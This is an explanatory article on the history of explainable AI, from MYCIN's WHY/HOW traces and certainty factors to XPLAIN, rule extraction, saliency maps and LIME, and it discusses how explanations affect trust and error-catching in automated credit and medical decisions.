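# Explainable AI: its history and its bearing on trust and safety in automated decisions

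## What it means to explain an automated decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research and engineering that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to people, including the engineers who build a system, the staff who act on its output and the members of the public it affects. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines about a person or a case, such as whether a bank grants a loan or which job applicants get an interview. Supporters hope that explanations will help people catch mistakes and judge when to trust such systems.

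### One refused loan

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) described five hypothetical credit applications in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK. One applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of the available credit. The algorithm refused the application based only on the number of debt collection accounts on the applicant's record from the previous 24 months. The researchers chose this case because the refusal was a mistake.

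Different people would ask different questions about this refusal. The applicant, whom researchers call the decision subject, would want the main reasons and some idea of what would reverse the decision. A loan officer who has to act on the algorithm's output would want to know whether it is sound in this case, and might look at how similar applicants fared. An engineer trying to improve the model would ask where it is more and less reliable. A regulator would care more about whether the whole system obeys the law than about one applicant. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) described needs like these in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which presents the toolkit of explanation methods they built at IBM. They concluded that no single method always works best.

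The interests can also conflict. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender may not want applicants to understand its system too well, in case they game it.

### What an explanation can contain

The most direct explanation is a trace, a record of the steps or rules that a system used to reach its output. For the refused applicant, a trace would show that the algorithm checked only the debt collection accounts. A justification explains why those steps are reasonable. Here it would need evidence that debt collection accounts predict missed payments well enough to outweigh a £180,000 income. A trace can therefore be complete and accurate even when the decision is bad. Some philosophers use "justification" more broadly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses it to mean the defence of using a model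 at all, considering everyone it might affect.

The computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished four problems people may mean when they call an algorithm inexplicable, which Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. The algorithm may be a trade secret, or it may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use rationally defensible information but still treat people unreasonably or unfairly. Or people may understand how it works but want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code. A clearer trace of the decision can help with complexity, but complaints about unreasonable or unjust rules call for a justification, which a description of the model's workings does not provide.

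The FCA algorithm was a decision tree, a short series of tests on the applicant's data, and a person can read a small tree directly. Most machine learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, are black boxes, meaning that people can see their outputs but cannot follow their workings. Engineers usually explain a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. A local explanation covers one decision and suits the applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, which is closer to what the regulator needs.

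Two forms of local explanation are especially common. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have been approved with £45,000.

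A counterfactual explanation is useful for recourse, meaning what a decision subject can change to get a different decision in future. It is much less useful for contestability, the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and that the institution should revoke it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note that someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct, while someone contesting it suspects an error. Several counterfactuals can also be true of the same decision, so it matters which one the institution discloses. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant would have succeeded with one more year of experience, and would also have succeeded if he were white. An employer could truthfully disclose only the first statement and so hide the grounds for a complaint.

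Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. More faithful explanations are often harder to understand. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. For example, an engineer might approximate a black-box model with a decision tree 40 levels deep, then cut it to 10 levels so that people can read it. Herman worries that if researchers grade explanations by how users respond, methods that agree with users' expectations will score well even when they are less faithful. Herman's argument is about incentives and does not include a measurement of how often this happens.

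### Trust, reliance and safety

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. A loan officer who follows a credit score, for example, risks a default. Trust is not involved when a person already knows the answer, because they risk nothing. For this reason, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

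Trustworthiness is whether a system deserves trust. Jacovi and colleagues define it relative to a specific commitment, so a credit model might be trustworthy on overall accuracy but not on equal treatment. People can also trust a system that does not deserve it. If a user trusts a product because its screens look polished, that trust will survive even if the model gets worse, and Jacovi and colleagues call it unwarranted. They propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A good explanation of a bad model should therefore make people trust the model less.

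Reliance is how people act on a system's advice, which may differ from how they say they feel about it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on a system they have doubts about because it saves time or reduces their workload. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

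Safety, as the word applies to automated decisions here, means that people and institutions prevent harmful errors, notice the ones that still occur and correct them. "Error" needs some care in lending, because a bank cannot observe in advance who will repay. It estimates the probability of repayment from recorded facts and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold, τ. Freiesleben and colleagues use this set-up to define two kinds of wrong refusal:

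- A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid.
- A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true features, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is above τ but the bank's estimate is not. Either the model is off or the records are wrong.

A bank that sets any realistic approval threshold accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid. An epistemically incorrect refusal, by contrast, breaks the bank's own policy. Explanations can provide evidence of such errors, but it is often weak. Suppose a feature attribution shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chance of approval. That looks wrong and suggests that the model makes mistakes in some cases similar to this applicant's, but it does not establish that this refusal was a mistake.

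The FCA experiment shows that an explanation can make people more confident but worse at noticing errors. Belton and colleagues randomly assigned 8,860 UK adults to one of four explanation formats and paid them for correct answers, including correct choices about whether to accept or challenge each of five credit decisions. The baseline format listed the data available to the algorithm without describing its logic. The other three listed the facts the algorithm had used and how important each was, and one of them also gave the exact decision rule.

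With the baseline format, 77% of participants rightly challenged the refusal of the £180,000 applicant, compared with 59% of those who saw the decision rule. In another flawed refusal, where the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, the share fell from 51% to 31%. Across all five cases, accuracy dropped from 82% to between 75% and 79%, while the share of people who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision rose from 72% to between 76% and 78%. Disclosure helped slightly when the error was a wrong entry in the applicant's data, with a gain of 2 percentage points in two of the three formats.

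Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it was sound, and so mistook a trace of the decision for a justification. The experiment did not test this directly. It also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show that people would do better with none. Confidence in one's own judgement is not quite the same as trust in the algorithm, although accepting a wrong refusal is still over-reliance.

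A persuasive explanation can lower safety. A loan officer or applicant may be the last person able to object to a decision, and an explanation that sounds right removes their reason to look further. According to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people may scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image-recognition models, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Language models raise a similar concern because they can write fluent reasons for their own answers. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) reports that researchers doubt whether such plausible reasons accurately describe the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues count persuasion among the goals of explanation, but only when it results from understanding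 how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

### From expert systems to language models

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules from specialists. Some of these, such as the medical program MYCIN, could show which rules they had used. Interest in explanation declined along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, although a DARPA programme produced a framework called Explainable Expert Systems in 1991. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, date the revival of interest to 2016. They attribute it to the need for tools to make sense of deep neural networks, new EU data protection law, and demand from industrial firms for explanations of safety-critical systems. The field has since turned to language models, which *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes as still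 largely opaque. These models can write out intermediate reasoning steps, which *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats as part of a new phase in AI explanation. In the newest systems, several AI agents divide up a task, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that this makes transparency and accountability even harder.

Confalonieri and colleagues divide the history of explainable AI into four lines of work, and "explanation" means something different in each. In expert systems, it is either a trace of the rules or a story that helps a particular user understand the conclusion. In machine learning, it is mainly a simpler model that approximates a black box. Recommender systems give reasons such as the purchases of similar customers. Companies may openly want these reasons to persuade customers, since that makes a sale more likely. Neural-symbolic systems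 combine a neural network with explicit rules and use the rules to explain what the network did.

A review by Confalonieri and colleagues found "no clear agreement about what an explanation is", or about what makes one good. One difficulty is that the answer depends on the audience. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of what the car's systems did, which would be useless to the driver in the moment. Confalonieri and colleagues also observed that most organisations using explanations gave them to engineers debugging their own models, not to the people the decisions affected.

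### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the research never tests explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database but identified only 128 (0.7%) that evaluated an explanation method with human participants. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and left out workshop papers, reviews and work in languages other than English, so the true share may be higher. Even if the search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%.

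Other kinds of evidence have their own limits:

- A system report shows that engineers can build a method and what its output looks like. It does not show that anyone understands the output.
- A case report shows what happened when one organisation used a system. It cannot show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.
- A mathematical test can show how closely an explanation matches a model, or prove that a method fails under stated conditions. An explanation that passes may still describe a bad model, or be of no use to the person reading it.
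- A survey records what people say about trust and explanations, which may differ from what they do.
- An experiment shows the effect of an explanation on people in a set task. The effect may change with a different task, different people or higher stakes.
- A court ruling shows what the law in one place requires an organisation to disclose. Whether the disclosure helps anyone is a separate question.
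- A philosophical argument can show why institutions might owe people an explanation, if one accepts its premises. It cannot show that existing methods provide one.

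## How expert systems explained their advice

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. A physician typed in facts about the patient and any laboratory results. The program then listed the organisms most likely to be causing the infection and recommended a drug and a dose. It used if-then rules from infectious disease specialists, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN recommended gentamicin because that one drug covered all four organisms the program had listed.

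### From debugging tool to explanation

Explaining its advice was an early goal for MYCIN, though not the main focus of the original design. Edward Shortliffe, who designed the program, wanted to see which rule it was working on whenever it asked a question, so that he could find faults. He added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, the team then realised that the display would also help physicians if it appeared in English. They gave each element of the rule language an English phrase with blanks, which the program filled in to make a sentence. This was the only explanation MYCIN offered when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

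In the same year Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay that changed the MYCIN team's priorities. Gorry's group had built a program to advise on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs possible actions by the probability and value of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought it also had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand if experts were to use and improve it. It also had to identify the facts and steps behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them. The MYCIN team thought ordinary physicians seeking advice would need the same things. Their RULE command fell short because it showed only the current rule, not the rule's purpose.

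Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW, as part of the work on TEIRESIAS, a companion program that became his thesis. When the program asked a question, a physician could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer. Typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served, and repeating it led up to the purpose of the whole consultation. HOW went in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the evidence for it.

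Both commands relied on a record the program kept as it ran, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry contained a goal, such as identifying an organism, and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. If a rule had failed, the record showed which condition was false, so physicians could ask about things the program had not done. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus. It replied that the relevant rule required a round organism and that this one was already known not to be round.

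### One rule, from question to conclusion

One of MYCIN's published rules, RULE036, concerns bacteroides, a group of bacteria. Its three conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen. If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence" of strength 0.6 that the organism is bacteroides.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To recommend treatment, it first had to establish which organisms needed treating, which required identifying them. It prompted the physician for the identity of each organism. If the physician did not know, MYCIN retrieved every rule that could help to identify an organism, including RULE036, and checked each rule's conditions. Checking a condition could mean trying further rules or prompting the physician for more information.

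Suppose a physician has reported that an organism is gram-negative and probably rod-shaped. The program now asks whether it is anaerobic, and the physician types WHY. Following the pattern of the published transcripts, with the wording slightly simplified, the reply would be:

> 1.0 This will aid in determining the identity of ORGANISM-1.
>
> Already established: 1.1 the gram stain is negative, and 1.2 the shape is rod.
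>
> Therefore, if 1.3 the organism is anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. RULE036

A second WHY would display RULE090, which uses the organism's identity to determine whether the organism requires therapy. A third would display the rule that governs the whole consultation, which has the program compile a list of possible drugs and choose among them.

The physician could instead type HOW 1.2 to ask how the program established the organism's shape. The physician had supplied that fact, and in the published transcripts the answer in such cases is "You said so", followed by the number of the question. For a fact the program had inferred, HOW gave the rule and the strength of the conclusion. If the physician now answered that the organism was anaerobic and later asked how the program had identified it, the program would reply that it had used RULE036 to conclude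 that the organism is bacteroides (0.48).

### Where the 0.48 comes from

The figure is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a statement. A value of +1 means the statement is known to be true, and −1 means the evidence has effectively disproved it. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is balanced. Physicians could attach a certainty to their own answers by typing a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that whole numbers were easier to enter and discouraged physicians from treating the figures as probabilities.

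Suppose the three conditions in the example have certainties of 1.0 for the gram stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.9 for being anaerobic. The program first takes the lowest of the three:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.8

It then multiplies this by the strength of the rule, a step that the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors* sets out:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The weakest condition therefore limits the conclusion. A clearer view of the organism's shape could raise the result to 0.54, but a better test for whether it is anaerobic would have no effect. A physician could use HOW to find out which condition was the weakest. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or less, the program treated it as false and dropped the rule.

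When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainties of x and y, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x). A second rule supporting bacteroides at 0.4 would raise the total to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account from the MYCIN project, acknowledges that totals climbed towards 1 very quickly under this formula, even when every rule was weak. Ten rules at 0.2 each give a total of 0.89.

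The early method for handling conflicting evidence caused mistakes. The program totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules might raise the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave a result above 0.99.

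When MYCIN printed a rule, it also put the certainty factor into words, describing evidence as "strongly suggestive" at 0.8 and above, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below that. These phrases could mislead, because most of the numbers combined the likelihood of a conclusion with the harms and benefits of acting on it. For example, the specialists gave extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas in patients with burns, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who read that there was suggestive evidence of Pseudomonas would probably think this described only how likely it was. The explanation did not mention that part of the number reflected the danger of missing it.

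### What a trace left out

MYCIN produced its explanations by translating the same rules that it ran, so when an engineer changed a rule, the explanation changed too. The main alternative was "canned" text, which programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program. Canned text can easily stop matching the code, and programmers have to anticipate every question. MYCIN's traces were almost automatically faithful to the rules it ran, but readers often could not tell from them whether a rule made sense.

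William Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, reused MYCIN's rules and explanations to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports being surprised by how little the explanations helped students. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently discolour the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this reason. A student who asked WHY would learn that the program needed the patient's age to apply the rule, but not why age mattered.

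Omitting the reason for a rule affects safety, because experts sometimes need to break the rule. A specialist who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent stained teeth can weigh that harm against a life-threatening infection when no other drug will work. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when to make an exception.

MYCIN also did not explicitly represent its own strategy. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule 543. In other places the order was deliberate, but the program did not record why. Some conditions in the rules controlled which questions MYCIN asked and were not medical evidence. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. In a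 trace, the age check looked like any other condition.

The rules also lacked much of the basic organisation of medicine. They never stated, for instance, that E. coli is a bacterium, and they could not express that one condition is a type of another. Clancey argued that people understand a rule by connecting it to a more general pattern they already accept. One MYCIN rule linked a low white blood cell count to three particular organisms. This rule is much easier to follow once a teacher explains that a low count is a sign of weakened immunity, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause infections.

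These problems affect the bacteroides rule less. Clancey classed it as an identification rule, which recognises a thing by its properties, and thought that pointing this out was enough explanation. Rules based on cause and effect needed much more explanation. Even physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. The explanations also had no natural stopping point, and a full explanation of the tetracycline rule would eventually reach the theory of chemical bonds.

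Clancey also noticed that a false explanation can be useful. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited the explanation, but the rule still worked. Testing whether students remember a rule or apply it correctly therefore does not show whether the explanation they were given is true.

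### Recording the reasons for a program

At MIT, William Swartout encountered the same problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The program reduced the dose for patients with certain risk factors.

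In informal trials in 1979, medical students and qualified doctors in training used the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes three kinds of question. Some were about the program's methods, which its existing explanations could cover. Others asked for a justification. One user asked why the program was temporarily reducing a dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. The remaining questions were about the meaning of terms. One user was unsure whether to describe a patient's kidney function as stable when it was abnormal but not changing.

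The program's traces could be confusing even when they were accurate. When a user asked how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, the program reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were bookkeeping. The trace never plainly stated that the program was going to lower the dose, which was the one thing a physician would want to know.

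Swartout explained the missing justifications by comparing a program to a recipe. A person can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Similarly, a program can give good advice even if its code leaves out the reasons for its steps, which the programmer needed in order to write it. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the program automatically and recorded the reasons for the program's steps.

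As Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sets out, the system kept two kinds of knowledge apart. The domain model held textbook facts, such as the effects of high calcium on the heart. The domain principles held general methods for treating patients. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, combined the two. To write the part of the program that guards against digitalis poisoning, it went through these steps:

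1. It started from a goal, which was to anticipate drug toxicity.
2. It found a principle for reaching that goal: if a patient has a condition that adds to a dangerous effect of a drug, give less of the drug.
3. It searched the domain model for conditions that fit. High calcium and low potassium both matched, because each can contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm that too much digitalis can also cause.
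4. It wrote a separate check for each condition, and saved the goal, the principle and the matching facts.

When a physician asked why the finished program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

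These justifications were closely tied to the program because they came from the facts and principles that had produced its code. They could still be wrong if the domain model was wrong. The published answers also explain why the dose should be lower but not how much lower, which a physician might want to know. XPLAIN obtained numerical weights by asking the developer for them. Swartout did not try to solve the problem of confusing terms, so a physician could misunderstand a question and still receive an excellent justification for the resulting dose.

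Swartout's 1981 paper printed the old and new explanations side by side, and the new ones are plainly easier to read. It did not test whether physicians understood them better or made fewer mistakes. A later framework, Explainable Expert Systems, extended the approach by adding explicit knowledge of how to reason, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. It generated the working rules from the combined knowledge and used the same knowledge to explain them.

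### Telling the reader a different story

Even a complete justification may be too detailed for one reader and too simple for another. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program stored a chain of causes and gave each concept in it a complexity score. It then left out concepts that were too simple or too complex for the user, unless they were especially important.

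In one example, a user with an expertise level of 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The answer had two steps: the gland raises calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes the stones. When the user asked for more detail, the program added that the gland causes bone to break down and that calcium builds up in the urine. The short answer summarized the long one, leaving out detail without changing the reasoning.

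Michael Wick and William Thompson separated the explanation from the reasoning. They observed that most explanations were little more than a trace of problem-solving steps, which suited engineers maintaining a system better than the people using it. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, they argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add further knowledge. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, and developed this approach further in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

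The explanation system Rex left the expert system unchanged. Once the expert system had reached a conclusion, Rex used its own knowledge to build a causal account that led from the data to that conclusion. An expert system such as MYCIN worked backwards from its goals and tried many rules that came to nothing, and few physicians would want to follow all of that. A reconstructed account could start with the patient's symptoms and leave out the dead ends. It could also include medical reasons that the expert system did not need for its answer.

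The account may describe reasoning that never took place. Suppose a program like Rex explained MYCIN's advice against tetracycline for a seven-year-old by mentioning the danger of stained teeth. The medical reason would be correct, and the explanation would be much better than a bare rule about age. But a physician might reasonably assume that MYCIN had weighed the staining against the severity of the infection, when it had only checked whether the child was under eight. XPLAIN could give a similar reason with less risk of misleading the physician, because that reason would have been used in writing the rule. Rex was an early relative of the post-hoc explanations that engineers now produce for machine learning models. In both cases, a clear explanation may not accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion.

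### Why the researchers wanted explanations

Looking back on the project, the MYCIN researchers gave five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself:

- **Understanding:** builders and users both need to follow the system's knowledge and reasoning in order to maintain it and use it well.
- **Debugging:** engineers build up a collection of rules gradually and need to find the faults in it.
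- **Education:** people who feel that they learn something from a system are more likely to use it again.
- **Acceptance:** potential users and managers need to be convinced that its conclusions are reasonable.
- **Persuasion:** a user may need to be convinced that a particular conclusion is correct.

Debugging depends on faithful explanations, because an engineer who reads an inaccurate trace will look for the fault in the wrong place. Education can sometimes do without them, as the story about bacteria eating glucose shows. Persuasion can succeed whether or not the advice is right. The researchers expected people who found the system's reasoning sensible in several test cases to be more likely to trust it in new ones. That is a good reason for trust only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Swartout also wanted explanations to help users notice when a program was working outside its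 area of expertise.

The MYCIN researchers connected persuasion to responsibility. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do to patients, even when they follow advice, so they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate and sometimes need persuading that it is. Their responsibility also requires them to reject bad advice, so explanations that always increased their confidence would not serve them well.

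A later Stanford survey found that physicians did want explanations, and experiments with auditors eventually compared the persuasive effect of traces and justifications.

### Why the work faded

In the early 1990s, researchers were still developing new methods of explanation, including Explainable Expert Systems and Rex. This work declined along with expert systems, which were expensive to build and difficult to keep up to date. Clancey had already found that people other than the original authors struggled to modify MYCIN's rules because so much of the thinking behind them was unrecorded. Better explanations added to the cost. XPLAIN, for example, needed a model of the medical facts, a set of treatment principles and an automatic programmer, and Swartout acknowledged that automatic programming still had difficult unsolved problems.

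The methods were also hard to apply to the systems that came next. MYCIN could explain its advice because people had written its rules using concepts familiar to physicians, such as the shape of an organism. XPLAIN could justify a program because it had recorded how the program was written. Training a neural network adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights to fit data. The network has no rules to translate into English, and nobody chose each weight for a medical reason.

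## How methods for explaining trained models arose

Unlike MYCIN, a trained neural network has no written rules to print. Preece (2018) notes in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that a trace of the rules a system applied may or may not be informative, but that the weights of a network with many layers are unlikely to be. Researchers therefore looked for other ways to explain a network's outputs.

Most of the substitutes rely on engineers being able to query a black box as often as they like, even if they cannot read it. They feed it real or invented cases, record the outputs and summarise the pattern. The methods differ in the cases they use and the form of the summary.

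### Extracting rules from neural networks

The first approach was to extract rules from trained networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that these networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explaining them. Some techniques derived rules from each unit inside the network and then combined them. Others looked only for rules that linked inputs directly to outputs.

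Going unit by unit often produced far too many rules for anyone to follow. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took the outside route with a program called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree that imitates the network:

1. TREPAN runs the training cases through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, ignoring the true outcome.
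2. It looks for the test that best separates cases with different answers. A test can be a simple threshold or a condition such as "at least two of these three things are true".
3. If few training cases reach a given point in the tree, it invents more and gets the network's answers for those too, so that at least 1,000 cases inform every test.
4. It extends the tree wherever that should do most to improve agreement with the network. It stops when the remaining branches are nearly uniform or the tree has 15 tests.

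Craven and Shavlik tried this on 303 heart disease records. The network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and TREPAN's tree 81.8%. C4.5, a standard program that learned a tree directly from the records, reached 71.0%. The fidelity of TREPAN's tree, meaning the share of cases in which it gave the same answer as the network, was 94.1%. It therefore differed from the network on about 18 of the 303 patients, and a physician reading the tree would not know which ones. On a task that involved recognising stretches of DNA, fidelity was 85.7%.

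TREPAN produced small trees. For one genetic data set, its tree used 10 tests, compared with 155 in C4.5's tree. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted tests and symbols instead. Their results therefore do not show whether a physician would have understood the trees.

TREPAN generates most values in its invented cases independently, according to how common each value is in the training data, so it can produce combinations that no real patient has. The network's outputs for these cases may be meaningless, but they still influence the tree. Several later methods have the same weakness.

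### Average effects

A person may only want to know how one input affects the output. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot for this purpose. To plot the effect of income in a credit model, an engineer sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves their other details alone, and averages the model's predictions. The engineer then repeats this at £21,000, £22,000 and so on, and draws a curve through the averages. For n applicants, the height of the curve at income z is:

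(1/n) × Σ f(z, other details of applicant i)

Friedman trained a model on 13,317 garnets to predict how much titanium each contained from its other chemicals and where it was found. Gallium and zirconium had the most influence on the prediction. Friedman plotted the prediction against both together and found that it barely depended on either one when the other was at its lowest. Separate curves would not have revealed this, because the curve for each element averages over the values of the other.

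The curves can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Confalonieri and colleagues reproduce plots from a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. Temperature and humidity are correlated, and the partial dependence plot shows a smaller drop in rentals on very hot or humid days than a method designed for correlated inputs does. The equivalent in lending would be to assign a £200,000 income to a student with no job and include the model's output in the average.

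Like other global explanations, a partial dependence plot would not tell a refused applicant whether income was the problem in their own case.

### Saliency maps for images

Neural networks became much more important after 2012, when one won a major image-recognition competition with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best entry (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the result an earthquake for the field because it persuaded engineers to accept models that nobody had designed to be readable. The average effect of a pixel is also meaningless, unlike that of an input such as "income", because the same pixel can be part of a dog in one photograph and part of the sky in the next.

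Researchers instead tried to find out which parts of a particular image mattered. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* covered up one area at a time and recorded how the output changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, found a faster way, which produces a saliency map. They treated the network's score for a category, such as "dog", as approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, valid only for images very close to the original:

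score(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here I is the image, b is a constant, and w holds one weight per pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Training already uses backpropagation to calculate how the network's error depends on its internal weights. Simonyan and colleagues used it to calculate how the score depends on the pixels, in a single pass through the network. Pixels with large weights, positive or negative, appear bright on the map.

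The maps contain information about where objects are. In a competition, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, although their network had learned only from category labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had also learned from labelled locations.

Knowing which pixels were important does not explain how they led to the answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which Rudin considers misleading. A reader who sees the dog's face highlighted will naturally assume that the network recognised a face.

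### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method meant to explain a single prediction from any model, whether it worked on text, images or tables. A simple model cannot imitate a complicated one everywhere, so LIME uses a simple model to imitate the complicated one only near the case in question.

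Suppose a model sorts messages from internet discussion groups by whether they come from a group about atheism or one about Christianity. To explain its answer for one message, LIME does the following:

1. It represents the message in a form that people can understand, such as a list of the words it contains. The model itself may use something much less readable.
2. It makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
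3. It runs each variant through the model and records the predicted probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the more closely the variant resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a sum in which each of a few words adds to or subtracts from the probability.

The simple model is the one that minimises this quantity:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

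In the formula, f is the black box, g is the simple model and πₓ weights each variant by its closeness to the original message x. The first term, L, is the local error. For each variant, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by the weight, then adds up the results. A difference of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the total for a variant with a weight of 1, but only 0.004 for a distant one with a weight of 0.1. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite above a fixed number of words, so that the explanation would always be short.

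The message classifier was right 94% of the time on test data, so an engineer might have trusted it. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this dataset and would probably fail on messages from anywhere else. In this case the explanation gave engineers a good reason to trust the model less and showed them what to fix.

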